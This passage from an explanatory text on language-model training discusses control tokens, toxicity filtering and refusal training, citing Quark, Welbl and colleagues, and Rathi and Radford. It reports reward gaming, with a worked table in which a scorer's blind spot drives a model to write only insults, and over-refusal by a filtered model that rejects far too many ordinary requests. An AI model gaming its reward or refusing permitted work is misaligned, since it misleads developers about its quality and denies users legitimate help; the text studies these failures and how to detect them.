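Fresh sampling corrects random errors but can multiply systematic ones. Suppose the scorer in the example wrongly rates each insult as harmless with a probability of 10%, whatever its wording. If an insult is misrated in one round, similar insults in later rounds will probably be rated correctly, and insults become rarer. Suppose instead that the 10 misrated insults share a sarcastic phrasing that the scorer always misses. Every new insult with that phrasing is then placed in the best group, so training can make the phrasing more common.

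The table uses five groups. It assumes that the model copies the best group exactly and that each round sorts only the newest 1,000 texts.

| Texts sampled | Insults, random errors | Average score | Insults, same phrasing always missed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 0.85 | 10% | 0.85 |
| After round 1 | 5% | 0.87 | 5% | 0.90 |
| After round 2 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.92 |
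| After round 3 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 100% | 0.98 |

The model that writes only insults gets the better score. This is reward gaming, in which a model scores well without achieving the aim behind the score. Real training would go wrong more slowly, because Quark keeps older texts and adds a KL penalty. Human raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's, so nothing this extreme happened in the toxicity experiment.

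Few studies seem to directly examine reward gaming in models trained with control tokens. The closest evidence is the test on Reddit summaries, where Quark scored higher than PPO on the reward but lost to it when GPT-4 judged the summaries.

Welbl and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results for other detoxification methods. As their models' Perspective scores fell, average human ratings of toxicity generally fell too. For continuations of tweets in African-American English, the average human toxicity rating dropped from 0.11 to 0.02 after heavy filtering. Raters also found the text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4%. The early reductions in toxicity were therefore real, even though most of what Perspective still flagged after strong detoxification was harmless.

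The usual loss on human text is a poor way to notice gaming. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts each text with a probability of at least $a$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln a}{n}$$

The same limit applies to a perfectly learned good token, because the conditioning formula multiplies a text's probability by its chance of earning the label, then divides by a number no greater than 1. Suppose the scorer gives the good label to only one in 100 texts about female actors. The model could then write about them almost 100 times less often, yet the loss per token on a 128-token text would rise by at most 0.036, which raises perplexity by less than 4%.

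A developer can count how often subjects, names and phrasings appear with and without the good token, and have people read the highest-scoring texts as well as the lowest. Developers should not use the training scorer to choose when to stop training. If its scores keep improving while human ratings or an independent scorer's scores do not, more training is likely to do harm.

Scoring better than human text is another warning sign. In the repetition task, for example, Quark always ranks the most varied text first, even when it is more varied than human writing.

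### Whether a model needs to see toxic text

The argument for labelling instead of filtering depends on bad text teaching the model something useful. For example, it might teach the model to recognise such text. Welbl and colleagues found some evidence for this in a model trained only on documents that scored at most 0.05 for toxicity. Its loss rose by 7% on clean documents but by 34% on probably toxic ones. The F1 score of a toxicity classifier that used the model's internal representations also fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

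A model that is worse at recognising toxic requests may be harder to train to refuse them. Rathi and Radford cite studies by Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) that found this in models pretrained on less undesirable text. Filtering alone also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*. But Nvidia's filtered model recognised offensive text almost as well as its labelled one, so the evidence on recognition is mixed.

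The experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggest the opposite for refusals. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pretraining data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

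| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a blank marker | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible but left out of the loss | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more than for ordinary requests | Far too many |

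A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about, but the result depends on how the developer filters the text. A test with only harmful requests would miss the failure in the last row, because a model that refuses everything would pass. The test also needs harmless requests, preferably including some that resemble the harmful ones.

Rathi and Radford think their result is compatible with the earlier findings on toxicity. Medical questions contain words that the filtered model has rarely or never seen, so it can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text often uses familiar words in a hurtful way, so recognising it requires finer distinctions. In support of this, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

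This favours keeping some toxic text in the corpus with a label, while token filtering looks more suitable for dangerous knowledge. But the experiment didn't include control tokens. A developer choosing between labels and filtering could train a small model each way, give both the same refusal training, and compare their answers to toxic and harmless requests.
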